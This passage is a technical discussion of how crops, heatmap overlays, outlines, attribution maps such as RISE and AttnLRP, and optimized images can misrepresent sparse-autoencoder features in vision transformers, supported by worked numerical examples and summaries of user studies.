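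Some methods avoid the question by cropping images before scoring them. Girshick and colleagues stretched each candidate region to 227 by 227 pixels, with a 16-pixel margin of its surroundings, before ranking the regions. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, likewise take random crops of images, enlarge them to the model's input size and record the activations. Nothing outside such a crop can have raised its score, so the crop, in the form the model received it, was sufficient to produce that score.

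Enlarging a crop also changes the scale of its contents. When a 96-pixel crop is enlarged to 224 pixels, everything in it becomes 2.3 times as wide, and a single 16-pixel patch becomes 14 times as wide. A feature for fine fur may stop responding because the hairs are now too thick, even if the crop kept all the context it needs. A feature for large curves may start responding to an eyelid. Stretching a region to a square, as Girshick and colleagues did, also changes its proportions.

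The score can also change simply because the crop is enlarged. If a feature responds equally strongly on 9 of 196 patches and all nine lie inside the crop, enlarging the crop spreads the same content over about 49 patches. The average activation rises more than fivefold, although the response at each patch is no stronger. The maximum activation doesn't have this problem, so it is the better value to compare.

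Padding keeps the crop at its original size and position and fills the rest of the image with grey, black or an average colour. But this adds four straight edges and a large blank area that photographs don't normally contain, and a feature may respond to those. ACE, an earlier method for finding recurring visual patterns, filled the area around image segments with a constant value, and Fel and colleagues argue that this can bias the result. The fill colour can also affect the model's prediction. For example, Achtibat and colleagues deliberately trained one classifier to rely on a thick black border, and black padding would add that cue to the image.

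Fel and colleagues defend enlarging crops because many current models are trained on crops, so an enlarged crop resembles their training data. This is a good argument for moderate crops. A common training recipe uses random crops covering 8 to 100 percent of the image's area, and a 96-pixel crop covers 18 percent. A single patch covers 0.5 percent, far below that range. Even within the range, enlarging a crop can change a feature's value, because training on crops teaches a model to give the same final label at different sizes but doesn't require every internal feature to stay constant.

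A drop in the value is therefore harder to interpret than a value that stays high. A researcher can learn more by repeating the test with a crop of the same size from elsewhere in the image, and by trying several fills. If the value falls with black padding but not with a blurred background, the padding is the more likely cause. The aircraft study used blur instead of a constant colour to reduce sharp artificial edges, but warns that blur may also make the image unlike any of the model's training images.

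### Crops with and without a location map

Fel and colleagues tested what people gain from seeing a map of a feature's location alongside the crops. Their method, CRAFT, finds features by collecting the activations of many crops in a matrix A and factorizing it as A ≈ UWᵀ, with no negative entries in U or W. Each column of W is one feature, which the paper calls a concept, and the matching column of U records how strongly each crop contains it. The crops with the highest values illustrate the feature. A separate concept attribution map shows which pixels of a given image raised the feature's value.

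A separate experiment tested whether a feature's crops look alike. People saw five crops from one class and had to find the one that belonged to a different feature. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The 36 machine-learning experts were right 70 percent of the time, and the 37 other participants 61 percent. With features from an earlier layer, which divided the original features more finely, the figures rose to 75 and 67 percent, though only the second increase was statistically significant. The crops had a recognizable theme, but both groups still missed the odd one out in at least a quarter of the trials.

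The main experiment measured whether explanations help people predict a classifier's decisions. In each of three rounds, online participants studied five images with the classifier's decisions and any explanation their group received, then predicted its decisions on seven new images without explanations. One group saw only the crops for each feature, while another saw the crops and the location maps. Other groups saw ordinary heatmaps of the classifier's decision or no explanation. The three tasks were telling huskies from wolves with a biased classifier, identifying leaves that are hard for non-experts, and telling kit foxes from red foxes, where the researchers wanted to explain complex failures. The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds, in percent.

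| Task | No explanation | Best ordinary heatmap | Crops only | Crops and location maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6 | 82.5 | 84.8 | 94.5 |
| Leaves | 75.2 | 85.0 | 84.6 | 86.1 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9 | 60.0 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

Crops alone helped a good deal in the first two tasks, about as much as the best heatmap. Adding location maps raised accuracy by almost 10 points for huskies and wolves but by only 1.5 points for leaves. In the last round on leaves, the group with crops alone did better than the group that also had maps, at 89.4 against 85.5 percent. For the foxes, both groups did worse than people with no explanation. Each group had only 22 to 32 people, so only the husky result gives much support to adding maps.

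Even that result may not be due to location alone. The crops summarize a feature across many images, while a map is specific to the image the participant is studying. The maps therefore also showed participants which features were present in that image, which participants with crops had to work out themselves. A group given a list of the features in each image, without maps, would have separated the two explanations, but the experiment didn't include one. Participants also had to predict the classifier's decision, which a person can do correctly without knowing where any single feature responds.

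Achtibat and colleagues asked people whether a black border had influenced a classifier's prediction. People who saw relevance maps for individual channels together with masked example images recognized the border's influence 89.1 percent of the time when it was real, and correctly ruled it out 72.6 percent of the time when it was not. The best of four ordinary heatmap methods reached 74.9 and 52.6 percent. But because the maps and examples were shown together, this study can't show how much the masked examples contributed either. Participants rated this combination the least clear of the five explanations, although they performed best with it.

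## Heatmaps and outlines drawn over images

An overlay keeps the whole photograph and marks where the feature's value is high, so viewers see both the surroundings that a crop removes and the location that a plain example image leaves out. To make one, a program enlarges the activation map to the size of the image, scales its values to a range from 0 to 1, converts them to colours, and blends the colours with the photograph. The researcher makes a choice at every step, and most of these choices are hard to detect in the finished picture.

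### From 196 numbers to 50,176 pixels

For a 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches, the program has to colour 50,176 pixels from 196 numbers. It can give all 256 pixels of a patch the same value, which produces plain squares. Or it can use bilinear interpolation, as Bau and colleagues did, which places each value at the centre of its patch and fills the pixels in between with weighted averages. Take four neighbouring centres with the values a and b in the upper row and c and d in the lower row. A pixel that lies a fraction u of the way across and v of the way down between them gets

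(1 − u)(1 − v)a + u(1 − v)b + (1 − u)v c + uv d

Suppose the patch on the dog's ear has the value 8.0 and all its neighbours have zero. After interpolation, the value falls from 8.0 at the centre of the patch to 4.0 at the middle of each side, and reaches zero only at the centres of the neighbouring patches. Some colour spreads over a square 32 pixels wide, four times the area of the patch, while the part above half the peak is a rounded spot with 61 percent of the patch's area. Interpolation thus creates a hot spot in the middle of the ear that fades towards the rim. The position and shape of the spot within the patch carry no information, because the model computed a single number for the whole patch, and the response could just as well come from a few hairs in one corner.

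Smoother methods can also create false peaks. If two neighbouring patches both have a value of 8.0 and the patches on either side have zero, a common version of bicubic interpolation puts 9.0 on the border between the first two, so the brightest pixel is at a point where the model produced no value.

The enlarged map can also be misaligned with the image. Some programs place the centres of the outermost cells at the edges of the image, which shifts the map outwards by up to half a patch near the border. Bau and colleagues avoided such shifts in convolutional networks by placing each value at the centre of the unit's receptive field.

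### How strong a response has to be to look red

The simplest way to scale a map is to divide it by its own highest value. This makes the peak of every image equally red, however strong it is. A researcher can instead divide every map by the feature's highest value in the whole dataset, but then a single extreme image can make all the others look pale. The table shows the peaks of three images under each rule.

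| Peak in the image | Divided by the image's own maximum | Divided by a feature maximum of 8.0 | Divided by a feature maximum of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Scaling each image separately does little harm when the examples are the images with the highest peak activations, because those peaks are usually similar. It does more harm when the researcher ranks images by mean activation, since a photograph with 40 patches at 3.0 then looks as strongly activated as one with a peak of 8.0. It is seriously misleading for weakly activating images, where an activation of 0.4 gets the same red as the strongest response in the dataset. A reasonable compromise is to use one scale for the whole feature and cap it at a high percentile, so that the few values above the cap all appear fully red.

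Many programs also subtract the lowest activation in the image before dividing. For most SAE features this changes nothing, because the lowest activation is zero. But a raw channel might range only from 7.0 to 8.0 across a photograph of the sea. Subtracting 7.0 turns an almost uniform response into a map that runs from deep blue to red.

### Colour on top of the evidence

A rainbow scale, which runs from blue through green and yellow to red, creates false edges, such as where green changes to yellow, even if the values rise steadily. It also shows zero as blue, so if an SAE feature is active on six patches out of 196, a blue tint covers nearly the whole photograph, and a viewer may mistake it for a weak response. A single colour that becomes transparent at zero avoids both problems.

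To blend the colours with the photograph, the program computes

new pixel = (1 − α) × photograph + α × colour

where α is the opacity. At α = 0.5, every contrast in the photograph is halved. Two neighbouring hairs with brightness 100 and 140 then differ by 20 instead of 40, and at α = 0.8 they differ by only 8. Colours suffer too. Take green grass with red, green and blue values of (60, 140, 50) and brown fur with (120, 80, 50). Under half-opaque pure red, they become roughly (158, 70, 25) and (188, 40, 25), which are both reddish browns. If the feature responds to green or to fine hair, the overlay hides the property that the viewer needs to see, and hides it most where the response is strongest.

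A heatmap drawn over an image can hide its texture. Showing an unmarked copy as well solves this but takes more space. Colin and colleagues put the heatmaps in one panel and the nine unmarked example images in another, so people could find the location in the first and see the texture in the second. Darkening everything outside the active region also leaves the texture visible, but it removes the surroundings, as cropping does.

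### Thresholds and outlines

An outline leaves the texture visible because it colours only a line. To draw one, the researcher has to decide which values count as active. Bau and colleagues set this threshold separately for each channel k, using all positions in all images of their dataset:

P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005

Suppose a channel has a 13 by 13 map and the dataset contains 10,000 images. That gives 1.69 million values, and T_k is the number that 8,450 of them exceed. The program enlarges the map A_k(x) of each image x to a full-size map S_k(x), and then keeps the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold:

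M_k(x) = 1 where S_k(x) ≥ T_k, and 0 elsewhere

The edge of this mask is the outline. Bau and colleagues built the masks to match channels with concepts such as "dog", for which people had marked the regions L_c(x) by hand. Their score is the intersection over union, with both sums taken over the dataset:

IoU = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Here is a small example for "dog", with areas in pixels.

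| Image | Mask | Labelled dog | Intersection | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| Dog indoors | 500 | 4,000 | 0 | 4,500 |
| Cat on a sofa | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Total | 3,500 | 7,000 | 1,500 | 9,000 |

The score is 1,500/9,000, or 0.17. The program includes the cat photograph because it contains labelled objects, and skips images without any. Bau and colleagues called a channel a detector if its score for a concept exceeded 0.04. When several concepts passed, they used the highest-scoring one.

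The masks cover only about 0.5 percent of the dataset, so even a good match can score close to the low cut-off of 0.04. If a concept covers 10 percent of all pixels and the mask lies entirely inside it, the score is only 0.05. If the concept covers more than 12.5 percent, as a common colour such as black easily could, no channel with a mask of that size can pass. A low score may therefore reflect the size of the concept more than a poor match. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the relative order of the networks. This supports their comparisons between networks, but not the label of any single channel.

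A fixed threshold solves the scaling problem for a person looking at the outlines. If T_k is 5.0, an image with a peak of 0.4 gets no outline. But the outline doesn't show whether a value inside it is 5.1 or 8.0. Its size can also mislead, because the program interpolates before it applies the threshold. Around a single active patch with value v and inactive neighbours, the mask is 32 × (1 − T_k/v) pixels wide at its middle. With a threshold of 5.0, the width is about 1 pixel for v = 5.2, 12 pixels for v = 8.0 and 24 pixels for v = 20. All three outlines come from one 16-pixel patch, so they differ in size only because the responses differ in strength.

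The 0.5 percent rule also works poorly for SAEs. Colin and colleagues' SAEs with 7,680 features have 38 active at each patch, so an average feature is active on 38/7,680, or about 0.5 percent, of all patches. Its threshold is therefore close to zero, and the mask covers nearly everywhere the feature is active. For rarer features the threshold is exactly zero, and because the mask includes values equal to the threshold, it covers the entire image. To avoid this, a researcher would have to compute the threshold from the active values alone.

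Gu and colleagues use a different rule to choose which patches of an image to edit. They rank the patches by activation and keep the smallest set with at least 80 percent of the image's total activation, with a minimum of four patches. In the earlier example of image A, with one patch at 8.0 and four at 5.0, this rule selects four patches. In image B, with 40 patches at 3.0, it selects 32. The rule adapts to features that cover large areas, but because the cutoff depends only on each image's own total, it also selects patches in images where that total is negligible.

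### Recording a value and causing it

The colours in the heatmaps described so far represent the feature's own values. An attribution map can have the same colours and smooth blobs, but Han and colleagues found that the two kinds of map often disagree for transformer features, so a reader needs to know which one a figure shows.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the attribution method that Colin and colleagues later applied to SAE features. It needs no gradients or access to the model's internal calculations, only the output for each altered image. Petsiuk and colleagues used it on classifiers. In one photograph of sheep, a classifier also gave some probability to "cow", and the map for "cow" was brightest on the only black sheep. The procedure for a single feature and a 224-pixel image is as follows:

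1. Draw a 7 by 7 grid and set each cell to 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, and cut a 224-pixel square from it at a random offset. This gives a mask with soft edges whose cells fall in a different place each time.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, which dims the hidden parts to black. Run the model on the result and record the feature's value.
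4. Repeat this for thousands of masks, then average the masks, giving each one a weight equal to the value it produced.

With N masks M_i, the score of pixel p in image I is

S(p) ≈ (1 / (N × E[M])) × Σ f(I ⊙ M_i) × M_i(p)

where f is the feature's value, ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication and E[M] is the average mask value, here 0.5. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, this is simply the average output over the masks that keep the pixel, if we ignore the fractional mask values that interpolation creates.

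Petsiuk and colleagues used f for a class probability, but it can be any single number. A feature with an activation map has many values, so the researcher has to choose one. If the researcher chooses the value at a fixed patch, the heatmap explains that particular peak. If they use the maximum over all patches instead, the peak may move when a mask hides it. In a photograph of two dogs, for example, the second dog's ear can supply the maximum while the first dog's ear is hidden.

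Suppose a feature has its peak on the dog's ear, and we let f be the value at that patch. The value depends mostly on the muzzle and a little on the ear itself:

| Visible parts | Value at the ear patch |
|---|---|
| Ear and muzzle | 8 |
| Muzzle only | 6 |
| Ear only | 2 |
| Neither | 0 |

The four cases are equally likely. The muzzle's score is the average over the cases where it is visible, (8 + 6)/2 = 7. The ear scores (8 + 2)/2 = 5. The lawn has no influence, so its score is the average of all four cases, 4. The activation map for this feature would be red on the ear and blank on the muzzle, while the RISE map is brightest on the muzzle.

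A region with no influence, like the lawn, doesn't score zero. It scores the average value over all masks, which is 4 here, so researchers usually have to subtract some baseline to make the map readable. If they rescale the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, the lawn gets 0, the ear 0.33 and the muzzle 1. But if the scores ranged only from 4.00 to 4.05, rescaling would also turn them into 0 and 1, and the most important region would look bright red even though hiding it made almost no difference.

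Because each mask hides about half the image, RISE can find evidence that appears twice, which covering one spot at a time misses. If a feature has the value 8 whenever at least one of the dog's eyes is visible, each eye scores 8. The lawn scores 6 because both eyes are hidden in a quarter of the masks.

RISE is slow, and its maps can be noisy. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another, so maps for nine exemplars of one feature can take 72,000 runs of the model. Some of their maps still contain background noise, partly because even thousands of masks are a tiny sample of the 2⁴⁹ possible grids. The noise may be worse for sparse features. If a feature stays active under only 1 percent of 8,000 masks, its whole map depends on 80 runs. The maps are also less precise than they look, because a mask cell is 32 pixels wide, twice the width of a patch,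 and RISE may be unable to separate the contributions of neighbouring patches.

Petsiuk and colleagues tested their RISE maps by removing pixels from the most important to the least and recording how fast the class probability fell. They summarized the result as the area under the probability curve, where a smaller area is better. On ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, RISE scored 0.108, while covering the image with a sliding 64-pixel square scored 0.142. In the reverse test, they added pixels to a blurred copy of the image, so a larger area is better. RISE scored 0.727 and the sliding square 0.662. These results are good evidence that RISE finds regions that matter to a classifier, but weaker evidence that it would do so for SAE features, which are much sparser than class probabilities. The removal test also favours RISE somewhat, because both black out pixels in much the same way.

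Colin and colleagues checked their RISE maps of SAE features against HSIC, another attribution method. They took the brightest point of each HSIC map and scored its position on the RISE map, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is the best possible score. The median was between 0.89 and 0.95 for all six models, so the two methods mostly place the important region in the same part of the image. But HSIC also works by altering parts of the image, so any error caused by showing the model altered images could affect both.

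### Maps in recent SAE studies and their captions

Recent studies use both kinds of map for SAE features, sometimes in the same paper. Gu and colleagues overlay activation values on example images for patch-token features, but use gradients to mark the patches for class-token features. Colin and colleagues describe their RISE maps as showing "where the feature fires", so readers could easily mistake them for activation maps.

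In their user study, Chiaburu and colleagues print a score on each region of the image instead of using colour. They average the activations down to a 4 by 4 grid and convert them to whole numbers from 0 to 10, where negative values become 0 and the feature's maximum becomes 10. For the study, they reduce these to 0 (low), 1 (medium) and 2 (high). The printed numbers don't tint the photograph or suggest a smooth gradient, and the scale is the same for every image of a feature.

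The coarse grid shrinks small responses, though. DINOv2 divides a 224-pixel image into 256 patches, so each cell of the 4 by 4 grid averages 16 of them. A single patch at 8.0 with inactive neighbours becomes 0.5, while a cell full of patches at 3.0 stays at 3.0. The scores therefore suit features for water or branches, the two features in the study, better than features for eyes. A finer grid would keep small responses, but 196 numbers in 16-pixel squares would be hard to read and would cover the photograph.

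A caption has to state whether the map shows activation or attribution. For an attribution map, it should also name the method and the value the map explains, such as the maximum over patches or the value at one patch. Either kind of caption should give the size of the original grid, how the map was enlarged, and the values at the two ends of the colour scale. A caption for an activation map might read "Activation of one SAE feature on a 14 by 14 grid, enlarged without smoothing. Transparent is 0 and full red is 8.0, the feature's maximum in the dataset. The peak in this image is 0.4." A caption for a RISE map might read "Effect of masking on the feature's value at the marked patch, from 8,000 masks with 7 by 7 cells. Colours run from this image's lowest score, 4.0, to its highest, 7.0." For an outline, the caption should give the threshold and state whether it is the same for every image.

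## When the brightest patch is not where the evidence lies

Self-attention copies information between patch tokens, so a transformer feature can reach its highest value on a patch whose own pixels did little to raise it. Heatmaps of the feature's values and crops around its peak then show where the copied information ended up, and a viewer may name the feature after whatever is there.

### How attention moves content between patches

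In an attention layer, each token p gives every token q, including itself, a score s_pq that depends on the content of both. The layer converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and then adds a weighted sum to token p:

w_pq = exp(s_pq) / Σ_r exp(s_pr)

new h_p = h_p + Σ_q w_pq v_q

Here v_q is a vector the layer computes from token q with a learned linear map. The map can move q's content to a different direction, so the model can store "there is a muzzle here" separately from "there is a muzzle somewhere in the image".

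Suppose an image has only two patches, one showing lawn and the other a dog's muzzle. The amount of muzzle content is 0 in the lawn token and 10 in the muzzle token, and v_q writes this amount into a coordinate that is empty in both tokens.

| Token | Score for lawn | Score for muzzle | Weight on lawn | Weight on muzzle | Copied muzzle content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 0 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
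| Muzzle | 1.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 |

Suppose an SAE feature takes the copied content, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with zero. Its value is 8 on the lawn and 1 on the muzzle, so a heatmap of the feature is red on the lawn. But if we blank out the muzzle, no muzzle content is left to copy, and both values fall to 0.

The lawn's pixels still affect the feature's value because they help set the scores. If blanking out the lawn made that token's two scores equal, its weight on the muzzle would drop to 0.5, the copied content would drop to 5, and the feature's value there would drop to 4. Half of the original value therefore depends on the lawn, although none of the copied content came from it.

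The main study of this problem uses CLIP ViT-L/14, which has 24 layers, each with 16 sets of attention weights. Content can therefore reach a patch through several intermediate patches.

### Tracing a feature back to the input

Han and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each layer of this model, on 500 million ImageNet patches. To explain a feature's activation on an image, they pass relevance scores backwards from that activation through the SAE's encoder and the transformer to the input patches. Their main method is AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation with rules for attention layers.

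They compared this attribution map with the ordinary activation map using an insertion test like the one for RISE, but they started from a blank image, added whole patches and recorded the feature's value. In the two-patch example, ranking by activation adds the lawn first, which leaves the value at 0, while ranking by attribution adds the muzzle first, which raises it to 4. The value reaches 8 in either order once both patches are added. Dividing the values by 8 and joining the points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.25 for activation and 0.50 for attribution.

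On the real features, attribution recovered the value faster than activation across the layers. It helped modestly even when a feature's peak and cause were in the same place. A longer follow-up, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026), describes the result a little more cautiously, saying that attribution "generally outperforms" activation ranking. It also renames the method from "Causal Feature Explanation" to "Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation". Dropping "causal" seems only partly right to me. The insertion test provides causal evidence because it changes the input, but it shows which patches are enough to restore a value on a blank background, not that the feature needs them in the original photograph.

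The clearest example is a feature that Han and colleagues named "Despair". In one image, its activation is highest on a patch of background floor, while the attribution map highlights spilled pills. They write that the feature fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. This is a plausible reading of the maps, but they report no test on images with the pills but no face, or the face but no pills, which would be needed to confirm it. Similarly, a "roaring face" feature also depended on eyes and a nose, not just an open mouth.

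To estimate how common such features are, the researchers looked through the first 100 features of each layer and flagged those whose strongest patches didn't match the attribution map. They call these features non-local. There were few before layer 9, and all of them belonged to the class token. The share then rose to a peak of about 14 percent at layer 22.

This is a rough estimate from a short paper. The researchers judged the features by hand and acknowledge that this is subjective. Even in a random sample, 14 out of 100 would be compatible with a true share of roughly 9 to 22 percent. The first 100 features may not be a random sample, because the SAEs are Matryoshka SAEs, which train the early part of the feature list to reconstruct tokens on its own, so early features tend to be broader than later ones. An error in an attribution map could also make a local feature look non-local.

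Some of the flagged features are abstract. Kim and colleagues named one at layer 22 "Three" because its attribution maps mark three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. Its peaks fall in seemingly arbitrary places, and no single patch could show a viewer the idea of three.

### Background patches that hold global information

Some large transformers also use plain background patches to store information about the whole image. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that a few patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model had vectors about ten times as long as the rest. They made up 2.37 percent of tokens, or about six in an image of 256 patches. These tokens mostly appeared where a patch looked much like its neighbours, as in a uniform background.

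The researchers trained linear models on individual tokens. These models identified a patch's position 41.7 percent of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8 percent from a high-norm token. High-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but they were better for classifying the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, one randomly chosen high-norm token gave 79.1 percent accuracy, compared with 17.1 percent for an ordinary token and 87.3 percent for the class token. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, where a high-norm token gave 69.0 percent and an ordinary token 65.8 percent. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the vision model learns to recognize patches with redundant content and reuses their tokens for global information.

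They didn't study SAE features, but such tokens could make a feature for a type of aircraft peak on a patch of empty sky. The tokens' length makes this more likely, since a token ten times as long can produce roughly ten times the feature value unless the researcher normalizes the tokens first. Han and colleagues used an OpenCLIP encoder, and Darcet and colleagues found these outliers in an OpenCLIP model of the same size. Some of the non-local features, perhaps including "Despair", may therefore peak on such tokens.

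Darcet and colleagues removed the outliers from the patches by training models with registers, which are extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts, though they used four in their main experiments.

Newer work has mostly kept registers. *DINOv3* (2025) reports the same outliers in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without countermeasures. It finds that four registers eliminate them, while changing the attention mechanism leaves some behind. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to a small set of neurons and adds registers to trained models without retraining them. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), which processes several frames together, uses registers to exchange information between frames and keeps them for later tasks instead of discarding them.

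Model size alone doesn't predict whether a model will have outliers. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the original study and confirmed its main findings for the largest DINOv2 model, but also found high-norm tokens in small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT3. It also found patches that receive unusually high attention without having unusually high norms, so a check of token norms can miss some odd patches.

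It is less clear what the outliers contain. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, trained separate SAEs on register tokens and on the longest 2.37 percent of patch tokens. The register features were mostly about high-level content, while the features from long patch tokens were mostly about texture and background. This seems to conflict with the idea that long patch tokens store global information. But the study used layer 8 of the small DINOv2 model, and Darcet and colleagues found outliers only in the three largest sizes, so the longest tokens in the small model may be ordinary ones.

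### Features that fire everywhere except on the object

Registers don't stop attention from copying content between ordinary patches. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a DINOv2 model with four registers and still found features, which they call "Elsewhere" concepts, that fire almost everywhere except on the object they depend on. In a photograph of a rabbit, such a feature is active across the surroundings but not on the rabbit, and if the rabbit is removed, the feature becomes inactive everywhere.

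The two-patch example can produce this pattern too. Suppose a feature takes the muzzle content copied into a token, subtracts the token's own muzzle content and replaces negative results with zero. Its value is 9 − 0 = 9 on the lawn and 0 on the muzzle, because 2 − 10 is negative. In effect, the feature indicates that the image contains a muzzle, but not at the patch where the feature is active.

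To check what caused the activation, the researchers used RISE, the random-masking method, running the model 8,000 times for each map. The maps consistently marked the animal as the most important region, although the feature was active around it. These maps are stronger evidence than an activation map because the masks changed the input, but the published examples cover only a rabbit, a fox and a cat.

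These features also matter for classification. Fel and colleagues trained 32,000 SAE features and measured each one's importance to a class by multiplying its average activation by its weight in a linear classifier. An "Elsewhere" feature was consistently among the three most important for several ImageNet classes. Using the average favours features that cover a large area, which is reasonable because the classifier also averages over patches. The researchers conjecture that spreading out the evidence helps the model when the object is partly hidden.

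Gu and colleagues report what appears to be the same kind of feature in DINOv3. They found that an "Elsewhere" feature influenced one class-token feature for birds more than any other patch feature did. This is a single example, but it comes from a different model and research group.

### Features without a place in the image

Class-token features have no activation map, so a researcher has to rely on whole images and attribution. Kim and colleagues describe one such feature, which they call "Green Image", whose attribution maps mark green areas all over the scene. The top images show that the feature responds most strongly to green scenes, and the maps show that the evidence comes from the green areas themselves.

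The layer where the attribution stops also matters. Gu and colleagues take the gradient of a class-token feature with respect to the patch tokens in the second-to-last layer, and keep the smallest set of patches that accounts for 80 percent of the total gradient size. This suits their purpose of editing those tokens. But by that layer the tokens have exchanged information many times. If a token on the lawn carries information about the muzzle, the gradient can highlight the lawn. Han and colleagues avoid this by tracing the attribution back to the input patches.

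Register features have no location in the image either. Fel and colleagues found hundreds of features that fire only on registers, but just one that fires only on the class token, which it does on every image. The register features they examined respond to properties of the whole picture, such as motion blur, lighting, lens effects and artistic style. An attribution map that spreads over the entire image may therefore be correct for a feature like motion blur.

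### What a viewer would conclude from each picture

The table lists what each kind of picture would probably contain for the cases above and for a feature from *Into the Rabbit Hull* that marks tokens on the left side of the grid, whatever the image shows. The entries are inferred from how each format works and were not tested with viewers.

| Feature | Whole images | Crop at the activation peak | Activation overlay | Attribution map |
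|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Despair" | Unhappy people and pills | Floor | Floor and scattered patches | Pills |
| "Elsewhere" feature for rabbits | Rabbits | Grass or other background | Everything around the rabbit | The rabbit |
| Aircraft feature stored in a background patch | Aircraft | Empty sky | A few specks in the sky | The aircraft |
| "Green Image" on the class token | Green scenes | None | None | Green areas |
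| Left side of the grid | Unrelated photographs | Unrelated patches | A band on the left | No consistent content |

The crop does worst because it removes the part of the photograph that caused the response. A viewer who saw nine patches of floor would probably call "Despair" a floor feature. Centring the crop on the attribution peak, as Colin and colleagues did, would fix this case. Whole images do better than usual here because they contain the cause, though the viewer still has to pick it out.

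An attribution map can also mislead. It would make the "Elsewhere" feature look like an ordinary rabbit detector, but someone who used the feature's values to outline rabbits would get the background instead. For the left-side feature, only the activation overlay makes the meaning obvious. Showing the attribution map and the activation overlay side by side can prevent both mistakes, and a clear mismatch between them is a reason not to name the feature after what appears at its activation peak.

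### Are activation maps usually enough?

These cases may be exceptions. Even at layer 22, Han and colleagues flagged only about 14 of the 100 features they checked, and almost every patch feature in early layers was local. Attribution improved insertion test results only modestly for local features. The blurring results in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* also give this view some support, but they come from a convolutional network, which has no self-attention to carry content across the image.

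The reply works well for convolutional networks and early transformer layers, but less well for late transformer layers, which many SAE studies use because their content is more abstract. If 14 percent of the features in an SAE with 7,680 features were non-local, about 1,075 would be affected. They may also be disproportionately important, as the "Elsewhere" features are for classification. A viewer often can't tell from the activation map which features are affected. Scattered activation is a warning sign, but a non-local feature with a single sharp peak on a floor looks just like a local one.

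Evaluations can also miss this problem. Gu and colleagues built a benchmark in which a model predicts which of two images activates a feature more, and they excluded features with more than 20 percent of their activation on the background. The exclusion is sensible for a study of fine differences between birds or cars, but it removes many of the features whose top images and overlays would probably be most misleading.

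Checking takes fairly little compute with a method such as AttnLRP, which needs one forward and one backward pass per image instead of the thousands of runs that RISE needs. A researcher can therefore compare the two maps on a few exemplars before naming a late-layer feature.

### When attribution maps disagree

The comparison is reliable only if the attribution map is accurate, and different methods can give different maps for the same feature. Han and colleagues compared AttnLRP with three other methods. Plain gradients measure how the feature's value responds to a tiny change in each patch. Integrated Gradients adds up these responses as the image changes gradually from blank to complete. KernelSHAP estimates each patch's contribution by running the model with different sets of patches hidden.

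For the feature that needs only one of a dog's eyes, let a and b be the visibility of each eye, from 0 (hidden) to 1 (visible), and let the feature's value be the smaller of 8 and 8a + 8b. With both eyes visible, a tiny change to either one has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the map is blank. Integrated Gradients instead adds up the gradients as a and b rise together from 0 to 1. The value reaches 8 halfway along, and each eye gets a score of 4. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures the effect of a tiny change to the image and the second divides the feature's whole value between the eyes. A viewer would conclude from the first map that the eyes don't matter and from the second that they do.

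Methods can also disagree because they handle attention differently. In the two-patch example, a method that treats the attention weights as fixed gives the lawn no credit, while a method that also traces the weights back to the scores that produced them gives it some.

Kim and colleagues report that AttnLRP did best in the insertion tests on SAE features, with Integrated Gradients close behind. But Integrated Gradients did best when they measured how features in one layer influence features in a later layer, so the preferred method depends on the test, even within one paper. The agreement Colin and colleagues found between RISE and HSIC is more reassuring, but we can infer little from it about methods that use gradients or relevance.

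When two maps disagree about a feature, the researcher can test the disputed regions directly. For "Despair", the researcher would cover the pills in one copy of the photograph and the patch of floor in another, using the same kind of fill, and compare how far the feature's value falls in each copy.

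## Images optimized to activate a feature

To make an optimized image, a program searches for pixel values that activate a feature strongly. Erhan and colleagues introduced the method in 2009, and researchers have since mostly changed the constraints on the search. An unconstrained search usually produces coloured noise, but when constraints are added, part of what a viewer sees comes from them rather than the feature.

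### Following the gradient

The program starts with an image x of random pixels and computes the feature's value on it, a(x). It then computes the gradient, which tells it how much a(x) would change if each pixel value rose slightly. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the next step as

x ← x + η ∂a(x)/∂x

where η is a small step size. The program repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. It usually ends near a local maximum, an image that no small change improves, and a different start can lead to a different one.

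Optimizing an image for an SAE feature can fail from a random start because the feature's ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If the feature is inactive on the starting image, the gradient is zero too, so the program has no direction in which to change the image. A researcher can instead maximize the number that goes into the ReLU, or start from an image that already activates the feature. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends the method to features inside image-generating diffusion models. It starts from an image generated while steering the model towards the feature.

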